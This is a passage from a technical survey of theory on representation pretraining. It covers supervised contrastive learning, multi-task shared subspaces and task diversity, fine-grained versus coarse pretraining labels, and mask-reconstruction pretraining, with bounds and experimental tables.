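Contrastive pretraining can also use labels directly. *Supervised contrastive learning* treats inputs of the same class as positives for one another and inputs of other classes as negatives. Ji and colleagues analyse a weighted sum of this loss and the masking loss. Labels have a clear advantage when the downstream task concerns the same classes, because two different inputs from one class have independent noise, so the encoder no longer needs masks that delete part of the signal. With $n_c$ labelled pretraining inputs per class and no unlabelled ones, the error bound is of order $\sqrt{dr/n_c}$, which goes to zero as $n_c$ grows, whereas the bound for masking levels off. But with few labels the random error is large, and masking on plentiful unlabelled data can do better.

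For transfer to a new task, Ji and colleagues give the example of photographs of cats and dogs on sand or in a forest. If the pretraining labels describe only the background, a supervised encoder doesn't need the features that distinguish cats from dogs, but those features help an encoder trained to tell individual photographs apart.

They model this with $T$ labelled regression tasks, each depending on one direction in the space of the $r$ hidden factors. If $T<r$ and the labels dominate the loss, the encoder learns the $T$ directions that the tasks use and loses the other $r-T$. The error bound then contains a term $\sqrt{r-T}$ that more data can't remove. This is only an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that labels do harm. However, the effect does appear in simulations with $r=10$, 1,000 labelled inputs and 1,000 unlabelled inputs. The entries below give the excess risk on a new task.

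| Weight on the labelled tasks | 8 source tasks | 20 source tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.007 | 0.0242 | 0.0223 |
| 0.37 | 0.0122 | 0.0079 |
| 1 | 0.0125 | 0.0055 |
| 148 | 0.0587 | 0.0079 |

In the simulations with eight tasks, a moderate weight on the labels halved the error, but a very large weight more than doubled it. With twenty tasks, a large weight did little harm because together the tasks covered all ten hidden factors. Ji and colleagues cite a similar pattern in earlier experiments by other researchers. Supervised contrastive learning improved accuracy on the original classes by 7 to 8 percentage points, but the average gain on new datasets was about 1 point or less. On SUN397, a collection of scene photographs, accuracy fell by 5.5 points.

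## How supervised pretraining on many tasks finds a shared subspace

In Ge and colleagues' Gaussian example, unlabelled inputs revealed nothing about the matrix $A$ in $z=Ax$. Labels can help even in this case, because a label that depends on $x$ only through $Ax$ reveals something about the directions in $A$. Labels for a second task may reveal directions that don't affect the first task's labels. The goal of supervised pretraining on many tasks is to capture all of these directions in one encoder.

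### One encoder and a hundred heads

Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, analyse the linear case. They assume that $T$ source tasks share $r$ relevant directions out of $d$. The label in task $t$ is

$$y=w_t\cdot(B^\top x)+\text{noise},$$

where the $d\times r$ matrix $B$ is the same for every task and the $r$ weights in $w_t$ belong to task $t$. Pretraining picks the encoder and the $T$ heads that together have the smallest squared error on all $N$ source labels, with $N/T$ labels from each task. The learner then freezes the encoder and fits $r$ new weights to the $n$ downstream labels.

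With $d=1{,}000$, $r=10$ and $T=100$, learning every task separately means estimating 100,000 weights. A shared encoder has 10,000 weights and the heads add only 1,000. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Du and colleagues prove

$$\text{excess risk}\;\lesssim\;\sigma^2\Big(\frac{dr}{c\,N}+\frac rn\Big).$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the label noise. The constant $c$ measures how well the source inputs cover the directions in which the downstream inputs vary, and it is 1 when the two distributions match. With $\sigma^2=c=1$, a million source labels and 200 downstream labels, the two terms are 0.01 and 0.05. Least squares on all 1,000 input coordinates has an excess risk of about $d/n$, so it would need about 17,000 downstream labels to reach the same total of 0.06.

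This comparison is firmer than one between two upper bounds, because $d/n$ is the best possible rate for any learner that has only the downstream labels if the target can point in any direction. Knowing that the target lies in some unknown ten-dimensional subspace doesn't help such a learner, since every direction lies in some ten-dimensional subspace.

The theorem requires more than $d$ labels per source task. In the example, each task has 10,000, which is enough to learn that task without the others. *Meta-learning of shared linear representations beyond well-specified linear regression* (2025) shows that this requirement isn't fundamental, because a learner with enough tasks can find the subspace from a single label per task, although it then can't learn any of the source tasks.

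### Two tasks that point the same way

Suppose $r=2$ and the relevant directions are the coordinates $x_1$ and $x_2$. If both source tasks have the label $x_1$, an encoder that outputs $(x_1,x_3)$ fits them as well as one that outputs $(x_1,x_2)$. If the downstream label is $x_2$, the first encoder is useless, however many downstream labels are used to train a linear head on it.

*Task diversity* measures how far the source tasks are from this situation. In the linear case, with each $w_t$ of length 1, it is the smallest eigenvalue $\nu$ of the average of $w_tw_t^\top$ over tasks. For two tasks whose vectors are at an angle $\theta$, $\nu=(1-\cos\theta)/2$, which is 0.5 at a right angle, 0.0076 at 10 degrees and 0 when the vectors are the same.

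To see why the smallest eigenvalue matters, suppose the encoder misses a direction $u$ in the shared subspace, and the inputs have variance 1 in every direction. The average error that this causes on the source tasks is

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T (w_t\cdot u)^2\;\ge\;\nu,$$

while a downstream task along $u$ has an error of 1. An error that looks small during pretraining can therefore grow by a factor of up to $1/\nu$ downstream. That factor is 2 for tasks at a right angle and 132 for tasks 10 degrees apart. The $r$ eigenvalues add up to 1, so $\nu$ is at most $1/r$. Du and colleagues assume that $\nu$ is of this order and that the downstream task favours no particular direction. If it may point in the worst direction, their bound can be up to $r$ times larger.

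*On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin, 2020) extends the definition to other losses and to nonlinear heads. The source tasks are $(\nu,\epsilon)$-diverse if, for every candidate encoder, the extra loss on the hardest permitted new task is at most $1/\nu$ times the average extra loss on the source tasks, plus $\epsilon$. Both extra losses are computed with the best heads for that encoder.

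Some condition of this kind is necessary. In 2016, Maurer and colleagues assumed only that all tasks come from the same distribution, and obtained a bound of order $1/\sqrt T+1/\sqrt n$. They also gave an example in which the $1/\sqrt T$ term is unavoidable. With 100 tasks, this term stays at about 0.1 even with a million labels per task. When the tasks are diverse, the learner can pool all $N$ labels.

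### A direction that only one task uses

Diversity can be low even when there are many tasks. Cai, Chakraborty and Kpotufe (2026), in *The Geometry of Multitask Learning*, give an example in which $T-1$ tasks use one direction and a single task uses another, so that $\nu=1/T$. They measure the error by the sine of the largest angle between the learned and the true subspace. Its square plays the same role as the source term in Du and colleagues' bound. Up to constants, the best possible error is

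$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{\nu N}}+\frac{\sqrt{dT}}{\nu N}.$$

With $d=1{,}000$ and 100 tasks of 100,000 labels each, this is about 0.10, whereas earlier upper bounds gave about 1, the largest value a sine can have. A learner with only the rare task's labels would also have an error of about $\sqrt{1{,}000/100{,}000}=0.10$, so in this example the other 99 tasks contribute essentially nothing to finding the rare direction.

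### From regression to classification

Tripuraneni and colleagues apply their definition to logistic regression, in which a weighted sum of the $r$ features determines the probability of each of two classes. Up to logarithms, their bound is

$$\frac1\nu\Big(\sqrt{\frac{dr^2}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac{rT}{N}}\Big)+\sqrt{\frac rn},\qquad\text{against}\qquad\sqrt{\frac dn}\quad\text{from scratch.}$$

With $d=1{,}000$, $r=10$, $T=100$ and 1,000 downstream labels, the last term is 0.1, and the bound for training from scratch is 1. But with a million source labels, the source term is 3.5 even at the best possible diversity, $\nu=0.1$. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 1.2 billion source labels.

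This again compares two upper bounds, and the square-root rates are slow. When the labels follow the logistic model, as the theorem assumes, ordinary logistic regression on all $d$ inputs has an excess loss of about $d/(2n)$ for large $n$. That is below $\sqrt{r/n}$ once there are more than 25,000 downstream labels.

Cai and colleagues show that finding the subspace takes far fewer labels than the logistic bound suggests, at least when the inputs are standard Gaussian. For each task, they multiply every input by its label and average the results. With Gaussian inputs, the expected average points along the task's direction. They stack the $T$ averages and keep the $r$ main directions. The error follows the formula given for the rare direction, and they prove a matching lower bound for binary classification. With evenly spread tasks, the squared error is about $dr/N$, or about 0.1 with 100,000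 source labels.

*Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification* (2025) proves a lower bound on the number of labels the downstream task requires when the subspace is unknown. The inputs form two Gaussian clusters centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, where $\mu$ has length $R$ and lies in the subspace. Any learner with only the downstream labels needs on the order of $d/R^4$ of them to reach a small constant error. A learner that knows the subspace can project the inputs onto it, which reduces the problem to $r$ dimensions. With $R=2$ and noise of standard deviation 1 in every direction, the best way to estimate $\mu$ is to average the inputs multiplied by their labels. Reaching about 95% accuracy then takes around 500 labels in 1,000 dimensions but only around 5 in ten. This separation holds for every learner, unlike the one Zhang and Cao proved for SimCLR.

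### A ReLU network and many binary tasks

Du, Tripuraneni and their colleagues assume that pretraining finds the encoder with the lowest training loss. *Provable Multi-Task Representation Learning by Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Collins, Hassani and colleagues, 2023) proves that gradient descent can find the shared subspace, even with a nonlinear network.

Collins and colleagues model inputs as standard Gaussian vectors in $d$ dimensions, where only $r$ perpendicular directions matter. Each input is positive or negative along each of these directions, which gives $2^r$ possible *sign patterns*. A task assigns a label, 1 or −1, to every pattern. With $r=3$ there are 8 patterns and 256 possible tasks. They compare this to brain scans, where the diagnosis may depend on a few features among many pixels.

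Their diversity condition is that any two different patterns have the same label in exactly half of the tasks. This holds if all 256 tasks are equally likely. It also holds for *parity tasks*, in which the label depends on whether an input is negative along an even or odd number of directions in a chosen subset.

The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, with weights $W$ that all tasks share, and a separate linear head for each task. $W$ starts at small random values and the heads start at zero. The part of pretraining that the theorem covers has just two steps:

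1. Each head takes one gradient step on the labels of its own task.
2. The shared weights take one gradient step on the average loss over all tasks, using the new heads and fresh data.

### How averaging over tasks creates positive pairs

Let $f_t(x)$ be the label of $x$ in task $t$ and $\sigma(Wx)$ the outputs of the hidden layer. After the first step, the head of task $t$ is proportional to the average of $f_t(x')\,\sigma(Wx')$ over that task's inputs $x'$. The network's output on a new input $x$ is therefore proportional to a sum of the labels $f_t(x')$, each weighted by the inner product of $\sigma(Wx')$ and $\sigma(Wx)$.

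Putting these heads into the hinge loss and averaging over tasks gives approximately

$$1-\eta\,\mathbb E_{x,x'}\big[\beta(x,x')\;\sigma(Wx')\cdot\sigma(Wx)\big],\qquad \beta(x,x')=\mathbb E_t\big[f_t(x)f_t(x')\big],$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Collins and colleagues call this a *pseudo-contrastive loss*. Two inputs that share a label in every task have $\beta=1$, so the loss falls when their representations align. Two inputs that share a label in half of the tasks have $\beta=0$ and drop out. Under the diversity condition, the pairs that remain are exactly those with the same sign pattern, so they act as positive pairs without any augmentation.

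One task can't supply this information, because its $\beta$ is 1 for every pair with the same label, even if their patterns differ, and −1 for every other pair. With $T$ random tasks, the average $\beta$ for two different patterns still fluctuates around zero by about $1/\sqrt T$, or 0.1 for 100 tasks.

The second step turns these pairs into features. Two inputs with the same pattern have the same sign along every relevant direction, so the products of their coordinates along those directions don't cancel on average. Their signs along an irrelevant direction are unrelated. The gradient therefore makes the relevant part of each neuron's weights grow by an amount proportional to $1/(2^r\pi)$ and the irrelevant part by half as much. Weight decay shrinks all weights at the same rate, and it can be strong enough to cancel the irrelevant part while leaving some of the relevant part.

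Ignoring logarithms and powers of $r$, the part that fails to cancel, relative to the relevant part, is about

$$2^r\sqrt{\frac dT}\,\Big(1+\sqrt{\frac{d}{N/T}}\Big).$$

At $r=3$ and $d=32$, it falls below 1 only with more than about 2,000 tasks. Simulations that run for hundreds of steps do well with 16 tasks.

### Labels and neurons for a new task

Collins and colleagues then freeze the encoder, add a second hidden layer with random ReLU weights, and train a linear head on the downstream labels. In this part, the inputs take a value of 1 or −1 along each direction. They add the second layer because no known result guarantees that a single layer of random ReLU neurons can separate every possible assignment of labels to patterns.

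The expected downstream hinge loss is at most $e^{\tilde O(r^5)}/\sqrt n$, where the tilde hides logarithms. The first layer needs about $r^5$ neurons and the second about $e^{r^5}$, so neither the number of downstream labels nor the number of neurons depends on $d$. But even at $r=3$, with the constants in the exponent set to 1, $e^{r^5}$ is about $10^{105}$. The theorem also requires $d$ to be at least that large, and the total number of source labels to be of order $d^3$ times a similar factor.

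This bound is loose compared with what a simpler learner needs. When $r=3$, the discrete inputs project onto only 8 positions in the true subspace. A learner can solve any task by recording the label at each position, and random draws cover all 8 after 22 labels on average.

Collins and colleagues also consider linear classifiers on fixed features without pretraining, such as a layer of random neurons. For parity tasks, either the number of features or the norm of the classifier's weight vector must grow like a power of $d^r$. With $d=1{,}000$, $r=3$ and a target hinge loss below one half, the number of features times the squared norm must exceed 41 million.

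This lower bound doesn't cover learners that search for the features. In the proof's hard cases, the relevant directions are individual coordinates, so a learner could check all 166 million sets of three coordinates against the labels. The parity of a wrong set matches each label with probability one half, so 40 labels almost certainly rule out every set but the right one. Pretraining lets a simple learner succeed on these parities, but a slower learner could succeed with few labels without pretraining.

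### Could one well-chosen task do the same?

Collins and colleagues prove that pretraining on a single parity task chosen at random usually isn't enough, even with infinitely many labels. With $r=3$, seven out of eight parity tasks ignore at least one of the relevant directions. The labels of such a task don't depend on the missing direction, and a linear head on the resulting representation again needs more features or larger weights as $d$ grows. As in the two-task example, the cause is a lack of diversity.

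The remaining task, the full parity, depends on all $r$ directions. Earlier lower bounds imply that gradient-based training needs at least on the order of $d^r$ labels to learn it. Pretraining on many tasks uses about $d^3$ labels in total, which grows more slowly with $d$ when $r>3$, although the other factors in this total are very large.

In simulations with $d=32$ and $r=3$, the difference is already large. Collins and colleagues compared 16 random parity tasks with the full parity as the only task. They divided the largest irrelevant part of the weights by the smallest relevant part, a ratio that started at 2.89, and report these values after 800 iterations:

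| Labels per task in each gradient step | Full parity only | 16 random tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.86 | 0.27 |
| 64 | 2.84 | 0.08 |
| 512 | 2.83 | 0.03 |

The run with 16 tasks and 8 labels per task used 128 labels per step, a quarter of the 512 used by the single-task run, but it did far better.

Full parity is unusually hard for gradient descent, though. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) studies single tasks whose label is a polynomial function of $r$ directions. Under generic conditions, a two-layer network trained layer by layer can learn such a task from a number of examples proportional to $d$, and its features span the whole subspace. One task can therefore be enough to find the subspace if its label depends on every direction in a way gradient descent can detect.

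Collins and colleagues also tested downstream accuracy with $r=4$ and 32 labels. After pretraining on one random task, the error rate rose with $d$ about as much as it did without pretraining, but it didn't rise after pretraining on many tasks. The single task had as many labels as the many tasks combined, and the number of tasks grew with $d$. Another experiment, with $r=3$, reached perfect test accuracy with 128 labels.

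Two further experiments support the explanation based on pairs. When all tasks had to share one head, the network didn't recover the relevant directions. Recovery also got worse when the tasks used one direction less often than the others. The exact fifty-fifty condition matters less. With infinitely many tasks and $r=2$, Collins and colleagues set $\beta$ for pairs with different patterns to 0, 0.1 and 0.5. After 600 iterations, the ratio fell from 2.29 to 0.09, 0.12 and 0.45 respectively, so overlap between the tasks slowed learning but didn't stop it.

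### Classes in place of tasks

Many networks learn from a single source task with many classes, such as ImageNet classification. Du and colleagues note that their analysis also applies here if the network fits the class labels by squared error. *Blessing of Class Diversity in Pre-training* (Zhao, Chen and Du, 2022) analyzes the cross-entropy loss that practitioners normally use. Its main example is a language model that learns to predict hidden words from a vocabulary of about 30,000 word pieces.

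In such a network, the last layer has a weight vector $\alpha_s$ for each class $s$ except one reference class, and the score of class $s$ is $\alpha_s\cdot h(x)$, where $h$ is the encoder. These weight vectors do the work of the task weights $w_t$. If the encoder loses a direction of the representation, the scores go wrong for every class whose vector has a component along it. *Class diversity* is the smallest eigenvalue $\tilde\nu$ of $\sum_s\alpha_s\alpha_s^\top$. For a linear encoder and a downstream task with few classes, the main terms of the bound are

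$$\frac{K}{\tilde\nu}\Big(\sqrt{\frac{dr^2}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac{Kr}{N}}\Big)+\sqrt{\frac rn}.$$

This is the logistic bound of Tripuraneni and colleagues with $K$ classes in place of $T$ tasks and $\tilde\nu/K$ in place of $\nu$.

Class diversity is zero unless $K-1$ is at least $r$. A vocabulary of 30,000 easily satisfies this, since language representations usually have 768 to 2,048 dimensions. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too few for a 2,048-dimensional representation, the size used in a standard ResNet-50, and merging fine classes into coarse ones leaves even fewer weight vectors. Because the weight vectors in Zhao and colleagues' analysis have bounded length, $\tilde\nu$ is at most of order $K/r$, not the order $K$ they treat as the favourable case. The source term therefore has an extra factor of at least $r$.

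The hidden constants are a bigger problem, because the proof multiplies by $e^{-10q}$ to turn cross-entropy into squared error, where $q$ is at least the length of the vector of all class scores. Giving one word out of 30,000 a probability of one half requires a score about 10.3 above the rest, so this factor is at most about $10^{-45}$. The theorem plausibly explains why a large vocabulary helps, but it gives no usable estimate of how many labels a large vocabulary saves.

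Zhao and colleagues also cite a classical lower bound of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ for learning a linear task from the $n$ labels alone. As with logistic regression, that rate overstates the error when the labels follow the assumed model and $n$ is large. For deep encoders, they compare only upper bounds.

### Loosening the assumptions

These theorems mostly assume that all tasks use exactly the same subspace or encoder. Cai and colleagues point to 2025 work by Tian and colleagues that allows the subspaces to be only similar, but its clean rates hold only when the tasks are well spread, so they don't cover rare directions. *Near-optimal and Efficient First-Order Algorithm for Multi-Task Learning with Shared Linear Representation* (2026) replaces exact minimisation with a more practical algorithm, but still assumes an exactly shared linear representation.

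The input distribution can also bias the estimated subspace. If inputs vary much less in one direction than in others, each task's estimated weights are noisy along that direction. When the direction is neither inside the shared subspace nor perpendicular to it, the noise can pull the estimated subspace towards it, and adding tasks doesn't remove this bias. In linear regression, Cai and colleagues correct the bias by rescaling the estimates so that their average noise is equal in all directions, finding the subspace, and then undoing the rescaling. A similar correction works for classification when all tasks have the same Gaussian input distribution.

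Diversity is harder to guarantee when tasks arrive one after another, because the first few may all point the same way. *Beyond Task Diversity* (Duong, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removes the diversity assumption for linear bandits, where the learner repeatedly chooses an action and sees a noisy reward. Its algorithm loses less reward than the standard guarantee for learning each task separately, up to logarithmic factors, once there are more than about $r\sqrt\tau$ tasks of $\tau$ rounds each and $\tau$ exceeds $d^2$. With $r=10$ and a million rounds per task, that is about 10,000 tasks. For prediction tasks, *Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure* (2025) refits the encoder on several tasks whenever the current encoder is insufficient for a new task. *Provable Data Scaling Law for Meta Learning via Complexity Minimization* (2026) uses complexity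 minimisation to transfer experience from many tasks to an unseen one.

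## Which features coarse and fine labels make a network learn

Class diversity, as Zhao and colleagues define it, requires the labels to depend on every direction of the representation. Their theorem also assumes that pretraining finds the best encoder, but gradient descent may stop well short of that. Suppose cats and dogs differ in both ear shape and fur. A network that has learned ear shape already classifies most photographs correctly, so its loss is low and little gradient remains for learning fur. Whether it also learns fur can depend on how finely the pretraining labels divide the animals.

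### Easy photographs and hard ones

*Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2024) uses a *hierarchical multi-view* data model. It has two superclasses, such as cats and dogs, each with $K$ subclasses, such as breeds. An image consists of many patches, each a vector of $d$ numbers. Each superclass has a *common feature* and each subclass has a *subclass feature*. All these features are vectors of length 1, perpendicular to each other.

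An *easy* image of a poodle has several patches with the common dog feature, about as many with the poodle feature, and faint noise everywhere else. A *hard* image of a poodle lacks the common dog feature, as a close-up of fur would. It also has a few patches with a weak trace of the common cat feature and one patch of much stronger noise.

The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, and each output has its own group of neurons. Each neuron takes the inner product of its weights with every patch, and a negative bias keeps faint noise from activating it. Hong and colleagues train this network in two ways on the same kind of images, drawing a fresh batch at every step. With coarse labels, the network has two outputs, cat and dog. With fine labels, it has $2K$ outputs, one per breed, and it predicts the superclass of the highest-scoring breed. Training with fine labels therefore requires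 no downstream labels, only a list of which breeds are dogs.

All the training images are easy. The two theorems say that, as $d$ grows:

- with coarse labels, the error on easy images goes to zero, but the error on hard images stays above a positive constant for any number of training steps up to a polynomial in $d$;
- with fine labels, both errors go to zero within polynomially many steps.

Both need $K$ to be at least a certain power of $\log d$, and the result for fine labels also needs $K\le d^{0.4}$.

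### Rare features grow slowly

The proof tracks *detector neurons*. Before training, the network's weights are random, and a few of its many neurons point towards a given feature, and only that feature, strongly enough to overcome their bias. These neurons are the feature's detectors. Each feature has almost the same number of them, so the untrained network responds about equally to ears and to poodle fur.

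A gradient step adds to each neuron the patches that activate it, weighted by how far the network is from certainty about the right label. The common dog feature appears in every easy dog image, but the poodle feature appears in only one dog image in $K$. With coarse labels, the detectors therefore grow at different speeds:

$$\text{growth of a common detector}\;\approx\;K\times\text{growth of a subclass detector}.$$

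Growth slows as the score rises, because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks exponentially with the score. By the end of training, the response to the common feature is of order $\log d$, and the response to a subclass feature is at most of order $(\log d)/K$, which goes to zero. If $K=50$ and the correct output leads by 7 on an easy image, the loss is about 0.0009, and the breed's own feature contributes only 0.14 of that lead. On a hard image, only that 0.14 supports the correct output, and the strong noise patch can easily outweigh it.

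Fine labels remove the imbalance because the neurons for the poodle output learn mainly from poodle images, where the common feature and the poodle feature appear equally often. The detectors for the two features therefore grow at similar speeds. Each would contribute about half of a lead of 7, so about 3.5 would remain without the common feature.

This effect also occurs without labels. *Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data* (2026) finds that in contrastive learning, weights grow faster in the direction of a frequent feature than in the direction of a rare one.

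### What the coarse labels leave out

In this model, pretraining on coarse labels is the same procedure as training from scratch, so the theorems show that fine-grained pretraining is more accurate than training from scratch on rare, hard images. If these make up 5% of test images and the coarse network gets half of them wrong, fine labels remove 2.5 percentage points of error. They don't reduce the number of labels needed, since each training image still has one, and a breed label is probably harder to obtain than "dog".

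The failure also depends on the learner, because the coarse labels contain enough information to classify hard images but gradient descent on this network fails to use it. Feature patches have length about 1 and ordinary noise patches are far shorter, so another learner could store every long training patch with the coarse label of its image. It would then give a new image the label of the stored patch that has the largest inner product with any patch in that image. For a hard image of a poodle, a stored poodle patch scores about 1 and patches from other breeds score close to 0. One training batch contains every breed, so this rule classifies hard images correctly from coarse labels alone.

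Leaving hard images out of training probably also matters. If a few were included, they would still have a high loss after the network had fitted the easy ones, and their gradients would keep strengthening the subclass detectors. Hong and colleagues argue that a network with a finite training set may overfit before it learns the rare features. That is plausible in practice, but their theorem uses fresh images at every step, so the network cannot memorise them.

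The theorem's detailed conditions require $K$ to be between $(\log d)^{20}$ and $d^{0.4}$. Ignoring constants, this is possible only when $d$ exceeds about $10^{122}$, far beyond values used in practice.

### ImageNet with merged labels

The experiments use much more realistic settings. ImageNet-21k has 12.7 million training photographs with 21,843 labels, which the WordNet dictionary arranges in a hierarchy. Hong and colleagues merged labels by moving up this hierarchy, pretrained a Vision Transformer (ViT-B/16) at each level, and then trained it on the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes. They obtained these accuracies:

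| Pretraining classes | Fine-tuned | Linear head on frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 21,843 | 82.51% | 81.45% |
| 5,995 | 81.28% | 78.33% |
| 2,281 | 80.26% | 75.66% |
| 519 | 77.53% | 68.95% |
| 160 | 75.53% | 63.65% |
| 38 | 72.75% | 57.35% |

An earlier version of the work, *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2023), reports that the same architecture reaches 77.91% when trained only on the 1,000-class data. Pretraining on about ten times as many photographs therefore did not help when those photographs had only 519 different labels. Coarse labels hurt the frozen encoders much more than the fine-tuned ones, as one would expect if fine-tuning can still learn some of the missing features.

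Only the top three rows match the theory's setting, though, because the other pretraining tasks have fewer classes than the downstream task. A second experiment on ImageNet-21k matches it more closely. Its downstream task is to decide whether a photograph shows a living thing. Pretraining on that same task gave an error of 7.90%, and pretraining on all 21,843 labels gave 6.56%. Hong and colleagues pretrained each of these transformers only once, so small differences between neighbouring levels may be due to chance.

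### Animals, plants and random labels

iNaturalist 2021 is a collection of photographs of living things with a biological hierarchy. Hong and colleagues used 500,000 of them and a ResNet-34, a convolutional network with 34 layers, to predict 11 superclasses. Every version pretrained and fine-tuned on the same photographs, so only the pretraining labels differed. They also made artificial fine labels, either at random or by clustering the representations from CLIP, a network pretrained on images with captions. The table gives the lowest error for each kind of label.

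| Pretraining labels | Number of labels | Error on the 11 superclasses |
|---|---|---|
| Biological hierarchy | 1,103 | 4.79% |
| Clusters within each superclass | 22 | 5.14% |
| The 11 superclasses themselves | 11 | 5.25% |
| Clusters across the whole dataset | 44 | 5.42% |
| Random labels | 1,408 | 6.10% |

Fine labels help only if they follow differences that matter for the downstream task. Clusters that could span two superclasses did worse than no subdivision. Pretraining on random labels did worse than the 5.87% from a single round of training on the 11 superclasses without pretraining.

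For the biological hierarchy, the error falls from 5.25% with 11 labels to 4.79% with 1,103, then rises slightly to 4.84% with 6,485. That rise is about as large as the variation between runs, but a ResNet-50 showed a clearer rise, from 4.20% to 4.33%. Giving every photograph its own label led to an error of 6.54%.

Finer labels also failed to help when Hong and colleagues split each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes into clusters and pretrained on those. The error was at least 23.4%, against 23.28% with the original classes. This may be because each original class has only about 1,000 images, so splitting it leaves few examples of each new class.

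These are all overall error rates. They agree with the theorem's prediction that fine labels help, but they don't show whether the gain comes from images without common features.

### When a finer task gets in the way

Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2025), in *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, examine the cases where finer labels don't help. They write the fine-grained loss as a sum of two terms. If $\hat y$ is the probability of the correct subclass and $\hat Y$ the total probability of its superclass, then

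$$-\log\hat y\;=\;-\log\hat Y\;-\;\log\frac{\hat y}{\hat Y}.$$

Suppose a network given an image of a cat assigns probability 0.6 to cat, 0.3 to dog and 0.1 to vehicles, and the coarse task is to tell animals from vehicles. The coarse loss is 0.11, so the coarse task is nearly solved, but the second term is 0.41 and still supplies a gradient that separates cats from dogs. This is useful only if the features that separate subclasses also help with the coarse task.

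Pirovano and colleagues tested this on four CIFAR-10 classes with small networks. Fine labels never helped the networks separate animals from vehicles, a task where a network can rely on wheels and paws. Fine labels consistently helped on an artificial task with cats and trucks in one class and dogs and cars in the other, where the boundaries between subclasses are also boundaries of the coarse task. The result for animals and vehicles need not conflict with that of Hong and colleagues, whose model also has an easy common feature, because the benefit in their model is confined to rare images, which hardly affect average accuracy.

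The benefit of fine labels also depends on the amount of training data. In an experiment on cursive Japanese characters with ten hidden neurons, fine labels did better than coarse labels when the training set was small and worse when it was large. With the large set, the fine-label network's accuracy on its training data had also dropped, so a network this small apparently had trouble fitting the harder task. Across datasets, fine labels tended to help when there were many weights per training example. That agrees with the iNaturalist result, where the ResNet-34 has over 20 million weights for 500,000 photographs. However, the pattern reversed for AlexNet, a larger convolutional network, at very high ratios of weights to data, and Pirovano and colleagues do not explain why.

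### Learning every feature by filling in patches

Pretraining can also make a network learn the neglected features without finer labels. In *Towards Understanding Why Mask-Reconstruction Pretraining Helps in Downstream Tasks*, Pan, Zhou and Yan (2022) analyse networks that fill in hidden patches of an image. They use the multi-view model that Allen-Zhu and Li introduced in 2020, which Hong and colleagues also built on. Each of $K$ classes has two features, such as the headlights and wheels of a car. Most images show both, but a fraction $\mu$ are *single-view* images, in which one of the two is weaker.

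Allen-Zhu and Li proved that a network trained on this task from labels alone learns only one of each class's two features. That feature happens to match the random starting weights better, so the network learns it faster, and it is soon enough to classify every image that shows both. The gradient then fades before the network learns the other feature. The network's error is therefore between $0.49\mu$ and $0.51\mu$, where $\mu$ is the fraction of single-view images, even when the number of labels is a large power of $K$. If a fifth of images are single-view, about 10% of all predictions are wrong.

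In the version that Pan and colleagues mainly study, a *student* encoder sees an image with some patches hidden and has to reproduce what a *teacher* encoder outputs for the full image. The teacher has the student's weights multiplied by a number above 1, so the student always has a larger response to aim for. The loss is

$$\sum_{j}\Big(\hat h_j(X)-\tfrac1\theta\,h_j(\text{masked }X)\Big)^2,$$

where $h_j$ and $\hat h_j$ are the responses of neuron $j$ in the student and the teacher, and $\theta$ is the probability that a patch stays visible. Each neuron has its own term in this sum. A neuron that has learned headlights therefore takes no gradient away from one that is learning wheels, whereas in supervised training all neurons share one loss, which falls as soon as any of them solves the task.

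Pan and colleagues prove that after polynomially many steps, each of the $2K$ features has at least one neuron that responds strongly to it, and no neuron responds strongly to more than one. They prove the same for a masked autoencoder, which reconstructs the pixels themselves, under a slightly stricter condition on the activation function. After fine-tuning on $n\ge K$ labels, the network classifies nearly all images correctly, including single-view ones.

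This comes closer than the result of Hong and colleagues to showing that pretraining reduces the number of labels needed, because the pretrained network succeeds with few labels while the other network fails even with many. But $n\ge K$ can't be quite enough, because randomly drawn labels cover every class only after about $K\log K$ draws, or roughly 7,000 for 1,000 classes.

The two kinds of image also differ less than it may seem. In a single-view image, the weaker feature's strength is of order $K^{-0.01}$, which is 0.93 for 1,000 classes and falls to 0.1 only at $10^{100}$ classes. Which feature of a class a supervised network learns depends on chance, so several networks with different random starts would together learn both features of most classes. Extra computation could therefore replace pretraining in this model.

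In a ResNet-50, masked pretraining followed by fine-tuning on ImageNet raised accuracy from 76.2% to 78.0%. After transfer to VOC07, a smaller collection of photographs, the pretrained network reached 91.1% accuracy, against 87.5% for the supervised network. Pan and colleagues also mapped which parts of an image each network relied on. The pretrained network often used several parts of a car where the supervised one used a single part, such as the front window.

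Later work is more specific about when masking helps. *Understanding and Enhancing Mask-Based Pretraining towards Universal Representations* (2025) derives exact test errors for several linear cases and concludes that masking helps only overparametrised models, and that the best masking ratio depends on the task and model size. *The hidden advantage of mask resampling* (2026) proves a separation between a masked linear autoencoder and PCA. It also predicts the accuracy of a linear head when the number of labels stays fixed as the dimension grows.

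### Supervised contrastive learning can erase subclasses

In Hong and colleagues' model, subclass features barely grow when the labels are coarse. A network trained with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls together the representations of all images in a class, can learn these features and then lose them. In the end state, called *class collapse*, every image of a class has the same representation, so a linear head can't tell its subclasses apart.

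Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, analyse a linear encoder on images with three kinds of feature. A class feature separates dogs from cats, a subclass feature separates fluffy animals from the rest, and each image has one of many irrelevant features, such as a grass background. With the supervised version of HaoChen and colleagues' spectral loss, every encoder that minimises the loss maps all training images in a class to the same point. This needn't hold for new images, because in high dimensions the training data leave many directions of the weights undetermined, and some minimisers still encode fluffiness in those directions. The minimiser with the smallest weights doesn't, so no linear head on it predicts the subclass better than chance.

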